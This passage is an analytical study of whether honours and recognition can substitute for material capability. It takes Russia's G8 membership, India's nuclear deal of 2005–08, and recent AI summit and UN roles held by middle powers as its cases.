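Russia and China both complained of Western condescension, yet China did nothing comparable to the annexation of Crimea. Krickovic and Zhang (2020), in *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline*, attribute the difference to whether each state's power was rising or declining. A rising state expects to gain rank anyway and does not want to jeopardise that gain. Others are also impressed by its success and willingly grant it higher status. A declining state expects to lose rank soon and has fewer achievements for others to admire, so it starts confrontations to force them to acknowledge it.

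Their theory implies that an honour will affect rising and declining states differently. A rising state may accept a modest seat as a step toward something better, whereas a declining state may see the same seat as the most it will ever get.

The dates only partly fit the theory. Russia was weakest and its rank was falling fastest in the 1990s, when Yeltsin usually gave way to Clinton after some argument. It fought Georgia after almost a decade of rapid economic growth. Krickovic and Zhang could answer that Russia was still declining in the long run relative to China and the United States, and that a state must recover some strength before it can take risks. That addition makes the theory more plausible, but capability then explains much of Russia's behaviour.

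### Ward's objection

Steven Ward's *Lost in Translation* (2017) challenges the basis of Larson and Shevchenko's argument in social identity theory. In the theory as psychologists devised it, mobility means that an individual leaves a low-status group for a higher-status one. If the boundary between the groups is closed, the individual has a reason to improve their own group's position through competition or creativity.

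Scholars of international relations who use social identity theory treat the state as a person trying to move into a higher group, such as the G7. Ward thinks this misapplies the theory. If the nation is the group, the people who might move are its citizens, and the boundary is closed when a Russian cannot become a member of another nation. On this reading, the theory explains little about how a state responds when others keep refusing it a higher rank, and so gives no assurance that admitting the state would make it more peaceful.

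Ward draws different conclusions from the theory. He argues that status-seeking turns into geopolitical competition when governments regard things such as territory or warships as markers of status and leaders believe they can change who ranks where. He examines Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan, which should favour his opponents, and finds serious problems with the link between repeated refusals and competition even there. In his book he argues, on other grounds, that denied status drives radical revisionism.

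Ward's two conditions explain the timing in Russia's case fairly well. Russia's leaders saw control over neighbours as a mark of great-power rank throughout the period, but they came to think they could regain that control only in the 2000s. Accommodation might then do harm if a government took each concession as proof that the hierarchy was weakening. Ward's abstract argument does not show that this happened.

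Anne Clunan, in the round table by Wohlforth and colleagues, disputes Ward's criticism of how her field has used the theory. Their disagreement is partly about what psychologists meant, and Larson and Shevchenko's case does not depend entirely on the answer. Governments apply to join clubs, and clubs sometimes refuse them, so whether a club is open may matter even if the theory's founders had only individuals in mind. In that case, however, the evidence has to come from diplomatic history, because laboratory findings about individuals would no longer support the argument. In a recent workshop paper, Checkel criticizes political scientists' reliance on the theory more broadly, saying that it often wrongly predicts how a group will see its opponents.

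*Quest for Status* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2019) covers some two centuries of history and measures status by several things together, including membership of international organisations, military clout and cultural influence. This measure suits a broad history, but it is less useful for judging whether recognition can substitute for material capability, because a state's status would rise whether it had joined a council or built a fleet.

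Both sides might be right in different cases. Kanti Bajpai notes in his review in the round table that established powers can fairly easily admit a rising state to the great powers' club, but find it far harder to change the order's norms and institutions to suit it. Recognition could thus satisfy a state that only wants to join. Russia wanted to join, but it also wanted NATO to stop growing.

### Respect or control

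The case that the West denied Russia real recognition is stronger than Russia's admission to the G8 suggests. The G7 finance ministers went on meeting without Russia, and at the Denver summit the seven leaders still discussed some economic matters among themselves. Russia could speak in its councils with NATO but could not block anything. Its cooperation after 2001 earned few visible concessions, and even the Jackson-Vanik trade law stayed in force. This record would let a Russian official argue that his country had received titles instead of respect, and would let Larson and Shevchenko argue that nobody had properly tried their advice.

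Russia's demands are evidence against the theory that recognition calms rivals. Russia tried to stop certain neighbours from joining NATO through the secret pledge Yeltsin sought in 1997, the treaty Medvedev proposed, and the draft agreements it sent to Washington and NATO in December 2021. Two months after sending those drafts, it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Seats and summits could not have met Russia's demand, because it required a promise about other countries. Those countries would have borne the consequences, which is partly why Clinton refused in Helsinki.

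The two readings overlap, because many Russian leaders thought that a great power by definition had a sphere of influence, so a wish for rank could produce a demand for control. But an honour can satisfy such a state only if it will accept something short of control, and there is little evidence that Russia would have done so after about 2004, when Ukraine's revolution threatened Moscow's position there. The answer is less certain for earlier years. More considerate treatment between 2001 and 2003 might have prolonged Russia's cooperation on terrorism and Central Asia, though it would probably not have persuaded Moscow to accept Ukraine in NATO.

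### The five questions

1. *What did the state want?* Before the offer Russia wanted to be treated as the equal of the United States, and it wanted economic help. It also wanted limits on NATO's forces in new member states and a promise that the former Soviet republics, above all Ukraine, would stay out.

2. *What did other states offer it?* They gave it a place at the G7's summits, a consultative council with NATO and assurances about nuclear deployments. The United States added finance to support $4 billion of investment and backing for entry to several economic organisations. It refused a binding treaty and any promise about the former Soviet republics.

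3. *What capability did it forgo?* It gave up none in return for the seats. Russia kept its nuclear arsenal, and the arms cuts discussed in Helsinki would have preserved its parity with the United States at a level it could better afford. Berger had pointed out that Russia lacked the money to replace its ageing missiles. The bases in Cuba and Vietnam, which it closed later, were expensive leftovers of the Cold War.

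4. *How long did the bargain last?* Russia sat with the seven from 1997 to 2014. Its acquiescence was under severe strain by the spring of 1999, recovered after September 2001 and ended with the war in Georgia in August 2008. The honour outlived the restraint by more than five years.

5. *What else explains the result?* Weakness explains most of Russia's restraint in the 1990s, and oil revenue made it easier to abandon. Fear of NATO forces near its borders, Putin's alarm at popular revolutions and the wish to control Ukraine all help to explain the wars. Western slights probably made Russian leaders angrier and gave them arguments to use at home, but the demand about Ukraine was already on the table in 1997, when relations between the two presidents were still warm.

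## India's nuclear recognition after its 1998 tests

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from the rule that had shut it out of most nuclear trade. India built its weapons before it received this recognition and kept them afterwards, just as Russia had joined the G8 without giving up any capability in return. The case therefore offers little direct evidence on whether honours can replace weapons. It offers better evidence on how recognising a capability that established powers had tried to prevent affects both the recognised state and the states watching.

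### Two classes of states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed only five states to possess nuclear weapons, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India missed the cutoff, as its first test was in May 1974. Paul and Shankar (2007), in *Why the US-India Nuclear Accord is a Good Deal*, point out that the treaty has no procedure for admitting a newly risen power unless it first gives up its weapons. They add that India had already missed a chance at a permanent Security Council seat in 1945, when Britain opposed it although Indian soldiers had fought on the winning side.

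Indian governments said they accepted the aim of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but objected to its discrimination in favour of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. They offered to join as a non-nuclear state if the five would disarm completely by a fixed date. The five had promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and in 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. India took this to mean that the five would keep their weapons permanently.

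Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, gave the objection its best-known name, "nuclear apartheid". In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) asked why India should devalue its own power while the five recognised nuclear states used nuclear weapons as a currency of power. In the article, the phrase refers to unequal protection, though people usually take it as a complaint about rank. Singh observed that nuclear weapons protected Europe, the Americas, Russia, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and that China had its own, which left only Africa and southern Asia without such protection.

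India's later conduct suggests that rank mattered too. The agreement it reached with the United States between 2005 and 2008 kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, and gave India some of the benefits of both. India continued to call for universal disarmament, but it accepted this privilege without waiting for all states to be treated equally.

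### Why India tested

India had serious reasons to feel insecure. China defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The Diplomat's *Is It Obvious Why India Cares About Nuclear Weapons* (2016) summarises archival research by the historian Jayita Sarkar, who finds that China's 1967 test of a hydrogen device convinced India that it could not defend itself against the Chinese army without nuclear weapons. Because India was non-aligned, it could not count on a Soviet or American guarantee. West Germany had such a guarantee and a seat in nuclear planning. China later helped Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Singh wrote that India was the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers.

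The political scientist T.V. Paul doubts that security alone explains India's nuclear policy. In the Stimson Center's *A Discussion with Professor T.V. Paul* (2024), he notes that India did not go on to build a deterrent after its 1974 test, even though the test had alarmed other governments and brought decades of restrictions. He concludes that India opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because of status, since a treaty that tied great-power rank to the bomb would have excluded India for good. His earlier article with Shankar gives a more ordinary explanation for the pause, citing domestic constraints and fear of sanctions. The article also describes India as a "reluctant proliferator" responding to its security needs, although it too traces India's hostility to the treaty mainly to rank.

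Domestic politics also mattered. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had long favoured nuclear weapons, formed a coalition government in March 1998 and tested within two months. Nuclear scientists and a vocal group of strategists stood to gain too. Singh denied that party politics was a motive, arguing that a single low-yield device would have been enough to please voters, whereas India tested a range of designs. That range shows that the scientists had technical aims, but the government could still have timed the tests for electoral reasons. However, the wish to test predated the coalition, since an earlier government under a different party had prepared a test in late 1995 and dropped it under American pressure.

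Security seems to explain India's decision to have a weapon better than its decision to test one publicly. By Singh's account, India and Pakistan had been secret nuclear rivals for at least eleven years before 1998, and hidden weapons can deter an enemy who suspects that they exist. Public testing made the deterrent more credible, but it also showed every government what India could do, which matters much more for rank than for defence against two neighbours.

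### When a weapon brings prestige

In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, O'Neill (2006) proposes that a state has prestige when members of a group generally believe that it has some desirable quality and this gives it perceived power in the group. He argues that testing a bomb brings prestige more effectively than social progress does because a test clearly succeeds or fails, attracts attention and symbolises power.

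The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* develops the same argument by distinguishing quality, reputation and prestige. A state has quality if it is accomplished, reputation if others think it is, and prestige, roughly, if each of them thinks the others think so. A clear public line helps create prestige. If India raised its literacy rate from 55 to 65 per cent, one government might be impressed but would not know whether others set the bar at 60 or at 90. When India explodes a nuclear device, seismographs around the world record it, and every government knows that every other government knows.

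Some scientists later doubted that India's largest 1998 device had worked as intended, but nobody disputed that India had tested. The 1974 explosion marked India's nuclear status less clearly, because India called it peaceful and built no arsenal for years afterwards.

O'Neill also argues that a state can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by refraining from using it. This works only if others already believe in the ability. Singh complained that India's restraint after 1974 had brought no measurable benefit, and he admitted that until 1998 others had only vaguely suspected what its scientists could do, so restraint looked much like inability. If established powers had wanted India's restraint to bring it prestige, they would have had to declare publicly that India could build the weapon and had chosen not to. That would also have told India's neighbours that it was close to being a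 nuclear state.

The Institute for Advanced Study's essay argues that nobody threatened India's existence and that the bomb left India less secure, since Pakistan built one too. APLN's *What Did India Gain by Getting the Bomb* (2020) likewise calls the security benefits illusory and the costs real, though it accepts that the tests may have been understandable. These judgments would count against Singh's policy even if his fears were sincere, but they do not show that status was his motive, because governments often respond badly to real dangers. The Institute's essay also warns that foreign pressure on North Korea and Iran makes defiance more prestigious.

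### Reassuring China

India's first exercise in recognition after the tests was to reassure China. On 13 May 1998 the *New York Times* published a leaked letter from Vajpayee to President Bill Clinton that justified the tests by citing a threat from an unnamed nuclear neighbour, plainly China. Cervasio (2023), in *Exercising status recognition sensibility*, reports that Beijing had reacted mildly to the tests, expressing "serious concerns". After the letter appeared, Beijing declared itself "deeply shocked" and pressed other governments to make India stop.

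Cervasio calls this a status dilemma, in which two states would each be satisfied with their rank if they knew what the other believed, but each mistakes the other's defence of its rank for an attack on its own. Chinese leaders wanted the world to see China as a responsible great power, so being publicly called a threat hurt them. They tried to prove they were responsible by leading the defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June their foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, chaired a meeting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who agreed that neither India nor Pakistan would gain legal nuclear status. Indian officials saw this as an attempt to keep China the only recognised nuclear power in Asia.

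The Indian government then realised that the letter had offended China and sent Singh to meet Tang in Manila in July 1998. Tang told him that only the person who tied a knot could untie it, and Singh replied that untying a knot takes two hands. India refused to apologise, but its officials repeatedly said over the following months that China was not a threat. The two governments resumed talks in early 1999, and India's president visited China in 2000.

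The Kargil war between India and Pakistan, a rival explanation for the thaw between India and China, began in May 1999, after the thaw was under way. Cervasio also considers Singh's parallel talks with the American official Strobe Talbott, which may have made Beijing more willing to deal with India. She gives them a smaller role, relying on both negotiators' memoirs, press reports and three interviews with Indian participants or observers. This evidence includes little from the Chinese side, and Singh and Talbott had reason to praise their own diplomacy in their memoirs.

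It is also unclear how much polite language mattered. Singh's article on nuclear apartheid appeared that September, weeks after the Manila meeting, and accused China of helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons and missiles. The thaw continued anyway. Beijing may have cared more about official statements than about an article, or both governments may simply have wanted a quieter border.

If Cervasio is right, a few sentences ended a serious quarrel between India and China and required very little of India. But neither state gave up any weapons in return, and the sentences did not settle the border dispute, in which soldiers from the two countries killed one another in 2020. China also rejected India's proposal that they jointly promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

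### Paul's theory of accommodation

Paul, in *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, defines accommodation as established and rising powers adapting to and accepting each other, and ending or substantially reducing their hostility. On this view, peace alone is not enough, because unequal states can be at peace without anyone adjusting their ranks. An accommodated state gains a larger share of the rights of global governance, or a sphere of influence, and is content with it.

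Paul grades accommodation by how far it goes. Britain fully accommodated the United States around 1900. The United States partially accommodated China in the 1970s by accepting its membership of the Security Council and later opening its market. He classes American treatment of India since 2005 as symbolic accommodation, which may or may not lead to something more substantial.

*Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers* (Paul, 2017) also divides accommodation into four types by subject. The table applies them to the US–India agreement.

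| Type | What it involves | What the agreement gave India |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological or normative | Both sides accept the order's core ideas and norms | A partial meeting of minds, since India adopted export controls but still rejected the treaty |
| Territorial | Both sides accept existing borders and spheres of influence | Nothing |
| Economic | The rising power gains a place in the world economy's arrangements | Access to foreign reactors, fuel and technology |
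| Institutional | The rising power gains a place and a voice in international bodies | An exemption from the suppliers' rule, without membership of their group |

Paul also separates accommodation from appeasement, which usually occurs when the state making demands does not stop where others expected. The distinction is sensible, but a government cannot apply it when deciding whether to make a concession. His definition of accommodation has a related weakness. If it includes the rising state's contentment, a bargain that fails to satisfy the state does not count as accommodation, so the theory cannot be proved wrong. It is more useful to ask whether particular concessions made a state more content, judging by its conduct.

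### The agreement of 2005–08

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India and would work to adjust international rules to allow it. Implementing the deal took more than three years. The two governments agreed in March 2006 on how India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, and Congress passed an enabling law that December. The two governments settled the text of their cooperation agreement in July 2007. In 2008 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a nuclear inspection agreement with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption in September, and Congress gave final approval weeks later.

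| Subject | Before 2005 | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenal | No legal recognition and no limit | Still no legal recognition and no limit |
| Power reactors | Most were closed to inspectors | India had 14 of 22 under permanent inspection by 2014, eight of them newly opened |
| Nuclear tests | A voluntary moratorium since 1998 | The same moratorium, now a commitment to Washington |
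| Material for weapons | India could produce as much as it wished | India still could, but promised to work for a treaty ending production |
| Exports of nuclear technology | India restrained itself by choice | India promised to follow the suppliers' guidelines |
| Nuclear imports | Most suppliers refused to sell | Suppliers could sell to the inspected plants |

In the interview *De facto, not de jure*, Ashley Tellis (2008), an Indian-American strategist who had advised the Bush administration, named three benefits for India: a change in a powerful set of global rules, access to nuclear energy cooperation, and a symbolic end to the "apartheid" that had kept India out of the elite. As the title indicates, India could now trade almost as if it were a recognised nuclear power, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty still did not define it as one.

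Paul's label of symbolic accommodation seems too weak for India's nuclear recognition. India's mines were producing too little uranium to run its reactors at full power, so the right to import fuel was a material gain. Permission to keep an arsenal outside inspection while importing fuel was also much more than an honorific role. Ward judges accommodation by whether others treat a state's claim to a right as valid. By that test the result is mixed, because the suppliers accepted India's practical claim but not its legal one.

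### Whether the deal rewarded proliferation

India kept its weapons and gained much the same access to civil nuclear technology that the treaty offers non-nuclear members in return for giving up theirs. Critics therefore thought that the agreement undermined the main incentive to join the treaty. Robert Einhorn, a former American official quoted by Paul and Shankar, observed that Iranians were already asking why they should give up uranium enrichment while India received cooperation. Others predicted that China would seek similar terms for Pakistan, and Russia for Iran, and added that India had promised little that it was not already doing.

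Some also feared that imported fuel would help India make bombs. For example, if its mines produced 500 tons of uranium a year and its power reactors needed 450, 50 tons would be left for weapons. If India then imported fuel for reactors that use 300 tons, its mines would need to supply only 150, leaving 350 for military use. Paul and Shankar reply that without an agreement India could have used all its reactors to make weapons material, so separating civilian from military reactors limits its output. Which effect is larger depends on whether uranium or reactors are scarcer, and in 2008 uranium was scarce.

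Paul and Shankar argue that more than 30 years of sanctions had hardened Indian opinion without stopping India from building nuclear weapons. Like Ward, they expect a rising power to turn against the rules if other states deny it status. An agreement, in their view, would instead bind India to rules it had previously followed by choice. They compare the policy with President Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1971–72, after which China's foreign policy became less revolutionary. They say other states could not claim the same treatment, because India had never spread nuclear technology and was a rising great power.

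The record since 2008 partly supports each side. China did build more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that a promise it made before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group covered them. But neither Pakistan, which tested in the same month as India, nor North Korea, which first tested in 2006, received an exemption, so a bomb was not enough to earn recognition. No new state has tested a weapon since 2008. The deal is hard to blame for the Iranian and North Korean programmes, which both began long before it.

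India's good behaviour was probably not enough by itself to win nuclear recognition. The Bush administration wanted a partner to balance China and a market for American companies, and Tellis thought that the president's instinct about India had driven the policy. An ambitious government would learn from this case that capability helps if a great power also needs its friendship. But India waited 34 years after its first test for access to nuclear trade, and it does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, though Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which gave up their programmes, do.

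The critics' main objection still holds. India's restraint before 1998 had brought it no comparable offer, and the offer came only once it had an arsenal that nobody expected it to surrender. Established powers cannot easily promise recognition in return for restraint to a state whose leaders can see that a neighbour got better terms by acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Unfinished bids

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. The group decides by consensus, and China has objected to admitting a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India joined three other export-control groups between 2016 and 2018. Its request for a permanent Security Council seat is harder to meet, since amending the UN Charter requires the votes and ratifications of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. President Barack Obama endorsed India's bid in 2010.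 In 2005, the group of candidate states that includes India proposed that new permanent members go without a veto for at least 15 years, so a seat on those terms would at first make India a permanent member without the most important right of that position.

By late 2025 India had neither a permanent seat on the UN Security Council nor full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In a Stimson Center discussion, Paul calls the Council often ineffective but still the leading marker of rank, and he thinks China resists India's claim because it wants to be first in Asia. He also compares status to alcohol, because the first drink satisfies and the next must be larger. This fits India's bids fairly well. India obtained an exemption from the Group's export rules in 2008 and later sought full membership, as one would expect of a government that treats partial recognition as a step upward.

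Partial recognition moderated Indian policy in some respects. India voted with the United States against Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 2005, two months after the joint statement, and it tightened its export controls. It has not tested since 1998, but it announced that moratorium seven years before the United States offered it anything. Recognition did not visibly restrain the growth of India's arsenal, which rose from an estimated 60 or 70 warheads when the agreement took effect to about 180 in 2025. India also now has submarines that can launch nuclear missiles.

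India also remained independent of the United States, its benefactor. Tellis (2025), in *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities*, describes American policy from Bush to Joe Biden as an effort to build India up in the hope that it would balance China, without asking for specific favours in return. India worked with Washington against Chinese pressure, but kept its ties with Russia and promoted a multipolar order in which the United States would be less dominant. Tellis regards this as a mistake for India, though an Indian official might answer that a great power is supposed to make its own choices.

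American support weakened too. Tellis writes that Washington gave India priority until Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. India still received honours, such as hosting a global AI summit in February 2026, but the tariffs showed how quickly a friendly government's regard can change. The suppliers' exemption survived because other governments had also adopted the rule, though its trade benefits came slowly. An Indian law of 2010 exposed foreign suppliers to claims after an accident, and no American company had built a reactor in India under the agreement by the time parliament eased that law in December 2025.

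### The five questions

1. *What did the state want?* Before 2005 India wanted protection against China and Pakistan, and a rank equal to that of the five recognised nuclear powers. It also wanted foreign fuel and technology, and it had opposed the treaty's two classes since 1968.

2. *What did other states offer it?* They offered nuclear trade, an exemption from the suppliers' rule and practical acceptance of its arsenal. They withheld legal status as a nuclear-weapon state, membership of the suppliers' group and a permanent Council seat.

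3. *What capability did it forgo?* It gave up no weapons and accepted no limit on their number. It did open eight more reactors to permanent inspection, and it could otherwise have used them to make material for bombs. That was a real concession, though uranium imports probably made up for it.

4. *How long did the bargain last?* The exemption has lasted since 2008, and India has kept its moratorium on testing since 1998. The moratorium cannot owe its origin to the bargain, but the risk of losing nuclear trade gives India a further reason to keep it.

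5. *What else explains the result?* The American wish to balance China explains most of the offer, along with commercial hopes and Bush's personal enthusiasm. India's need for energy explains much of its acceptance. Its restraint on testing also owes something to the sanctions that followed the 1998 tests and to the data it had already collected from them.

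## Honours already given to states outside the AI frontier

In February 2026 India hosted the world's main AI summit, although no Indian company had trained a model to match the American and Chinese leaders. The order was reversed with nuclear weapons, which India built before other governments accepted them. Several other states outside the AI frontier host summits, chair UN meetings or belong to new international bodies, and many of them are also trying to build their own models.

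*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI middle powers" for states that have no frontier developer but whose markets, regional influence or laws affect how people use models built elsewhere. It takes its frontier threshold from a 2025 Californian law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. By published estimates of the computing power used in training, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold.

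### What the holders can do

| Role | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host of an AI summit | Britain (2023), South Korea with Britain (2024), France with India as co-chair (2025), India (2026) | Choose the theme and draft a declaration that binds nobody |
| Member of the UN's scientific panel on AI | 40 individuals, until February 2029 | Help write a yearly report that may not prescribe policy |
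| Co-chair of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | El Salvador and Estonia (2026), South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis (2027) | Choose the main topics and write the summary |
| Member of the network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members in 2024, including Kenya, Singapore and the United States | Compare methods of testing models |
| Founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, with headquarters in Shanghai | Join in cooperation, with no announced power over developers |

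A summit host influences what governments talk about. Britain's summit focused on catastrophic risks, whereas France's theme of "action" and India's of "impact" moved attention towards investment and development. But a host cannot make its guests agree. The United States and Britain, for example, refused to sign the Paris declaration.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for both UN roles and excludes military AI. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members serve in a personal capacity, so no state formally has a seat, but governments treat them as national representatives. Ukraine, for example, abstained in the vote on the list because of the expert Russia had nominated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel,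 Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

That vote, in February 2026, went 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Recognition matters most when it comes from high-ranking states, and here one of the two leading AI powers rejected the bodies giving the honours.

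The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The organisers promised every government "an equal seat" in their release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A seat that everyone has signals no rank, so only the chairing roles confer distinction. El Salvador's ambassador called hers "truly an honor". Spain's Foreign Ministry describes Spain and Costa Rica's part in negotiating the resolution as "key to reaching the consensus".

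The 2027 chairs have slightly more to do. Under the resolution, they are to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a UN review of digital policy. South Korea's ambassador therefore has some influence over wording, but none over what companies build. The General Assembly may decide during the same review whether the panel and the dialogue continue, so these honours could be short-lived.

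Members of the institute network share methods for testing advanced models. The network has no authority over developers, and its members have little more authority over them at home. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings. None of the twenty outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

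China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes broad aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and names Shanghai as the headquarters. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to sign, which suggests that their governments valued the occasion. But the clearest honour went to China, because it hosts the headquarters.

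### India before and after the New Delhi summit

The Indian government presented the New Delhi meeting as the first global AI summit in the Global South, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi called it proof of the country's rapid progress in science and technology. He thus described the honour as a sign of capability rather than a replacement for it. The state's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, began before India took on the summit role and continued alongside it.

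| Date | Summit role | Domestic programme |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | None | The cabinet approves 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years and a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI |
| January 2025 | Modi is about to co-chair the Paris summit | The government reports securing 18,693 GPUs and says India will build its own large language model |
| February 2025 | Modi co-chairs in Paris and offers to host the next summit | In his opening address in Paris he says India is building its own large language model |
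| April–May 2025 | India prepares to host | The government picks Sarvam, a start-up, to train a national model on 4,096 GPUs, and the total reaches 34,333 |
| February 2026 | India hosts | The total passes 38,000, the government announces 20,000 more, and Sarvam presents a model with 105 billion parameters |

The evidence from spending is less clear. The budget presented on 1 February 2026, two weeks before the summit, gave the mission 10 billion rupees for the coming year. That was half the amount originally budgeted for the year before, and less than half the yearly average implied by the five-year plan. Slow spending is a simpler explanation for this cut than substitution, since the government expected the mission to use only 8 billion of the previous year's 20 billion. The promise of 20,000 more GPUs, made during the summit, also suggests that the government had not lost interest.

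It is also worth asking whether India could have reached the frontier. Suppose that each of Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs can do 10^15 calculations a second and manages 40 per cent of that in practice. Six months, or about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, of continuous training would then give:

4,096 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 1.6 × 10^7 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 calculations

That is about a quarter of the Californian threshold. To reach it in the same time, Sarvam would have needed roughly 16,000 such chips. India has more chips than that on paper, but they are of several types, belong to several private suppliers and serve many users. If India gave one company most of its subsidised chips, it could probably train a model that the law would classify as frontier, but it could not yet match the leading developers, who have gone well beyond the threshold.

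### Other hosts

South Korea hosted an AI summit in May 2024 and has since built AI capacity much faster than India. President Lee Jae Myung's government asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's figure. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for the government. A year later South Korea's UN envoy was named co-chair of the global AI governance dialogue. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), the country wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers under Lee.

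France used its summit to raise money. On the eve of the Paris meeting in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in pledged AI investment, most of it private. The pledges included tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates.

Britain at first moved in the opposite direction. In August 2024, nine months after the Bletchley Park summit, a new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A change of government and a tight budget explain the cut better than satisfaction with having hosted a summit. Chatham House, a London think tank, regards the 2014 sale of the British company DeepMind to Google as a major strategic loss, which suggests that Britain is not content with its honours.

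The United Arab Emirates comes closest to having given something up. It co-chaired a separate dialogue on AI governance in July 2025, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But according to Chatham House, the Emirates gave up its aspiration to full technological independence in exchange for access to American models and a large data-centre project. These were material benefits rather than honours, and the Emirates still trains its own models.

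These governments kept building after they were honoured, which shows that honours do not remove the wish to build. It does not show that honours fail as a substitute, because none of them received its honour on condition that it stay out of frontier AI. The consultations before the Geneva dialogue also suggest that governments still want to build. They were the only group of participants to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

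### Whom the honours impress

A government might value a summit because it raises the government's standing with other governments or with its own voters. Beaumont (2020), in *The Grammar of Status Competition*, concentrates on the voters, who can take pride in a ranking that nobody abroad accepts. He compares this with Benedict Anderson's idea of the nation as an imagined community, whose stories about itself can inspire people without being accurate or accepted elsewhere. If Beaumont is right, several states can win at the same time, because each can compete in a ranking it made itself.

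Britain's government calls its AI market the third largest in the world, and South Korea aims for the top three. At Davos in January 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, rejected the suggestion that India belonged to a second tier of AI powers, citing a Stanford University index that ranked it third. The index includes measures such as talent and research, so a country can do well in it without a frontier model.

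Vaishnaw also argued that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could do 95 per cent of the work and that the returns would come from using AI cheaply and widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) similarly advises middle powers to secure access to imported frontier AI and adapt their governments and economies to it. A ranking based on use could make restraint easier to defend at home, which would fit Larson and Shevchenko's expectation that some states will seek distinction in a different field. But the Indian government, evidently unwilling to rely on Vaishnaw's argument alone, was at the same time supplying subsidised chips for Sarvam's model, which has more than twice as many parameters as he considered necessary for most work.

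A government's opponents can also dispute the ranking. During the New Delhi summit, an Indian university presented a Chinese-made robot dog as its own work. Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, called the event a "disorganised PR spectacle" and complained that it showcased Chinese products, judging the honour by what India could make. In that setting, hosting a summit makes a lack of domestic technology more politically damaging because it draws attention to the gap.

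The effect abroad is harder to see. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for chips and minerals, on the sidelines of the summit. But Washington had strategic reasons to want India in the pact whether or not it hosted the summit. Some of the people whom such honours should impress are plainly sceptical about them. At the UN in Geneva, a questioner asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the organisation could give the Global South real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports her reply that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

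### A dialogue between two governments

In late September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. No other state takes part in the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the two countries would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

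India objected publicly within two weeks. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) quotes Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, as saying it was "very important" that India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries take part in the consultations that lead to regulation. Wilhelm II also demanded that Germany be consulted in 1900, though far less politely.

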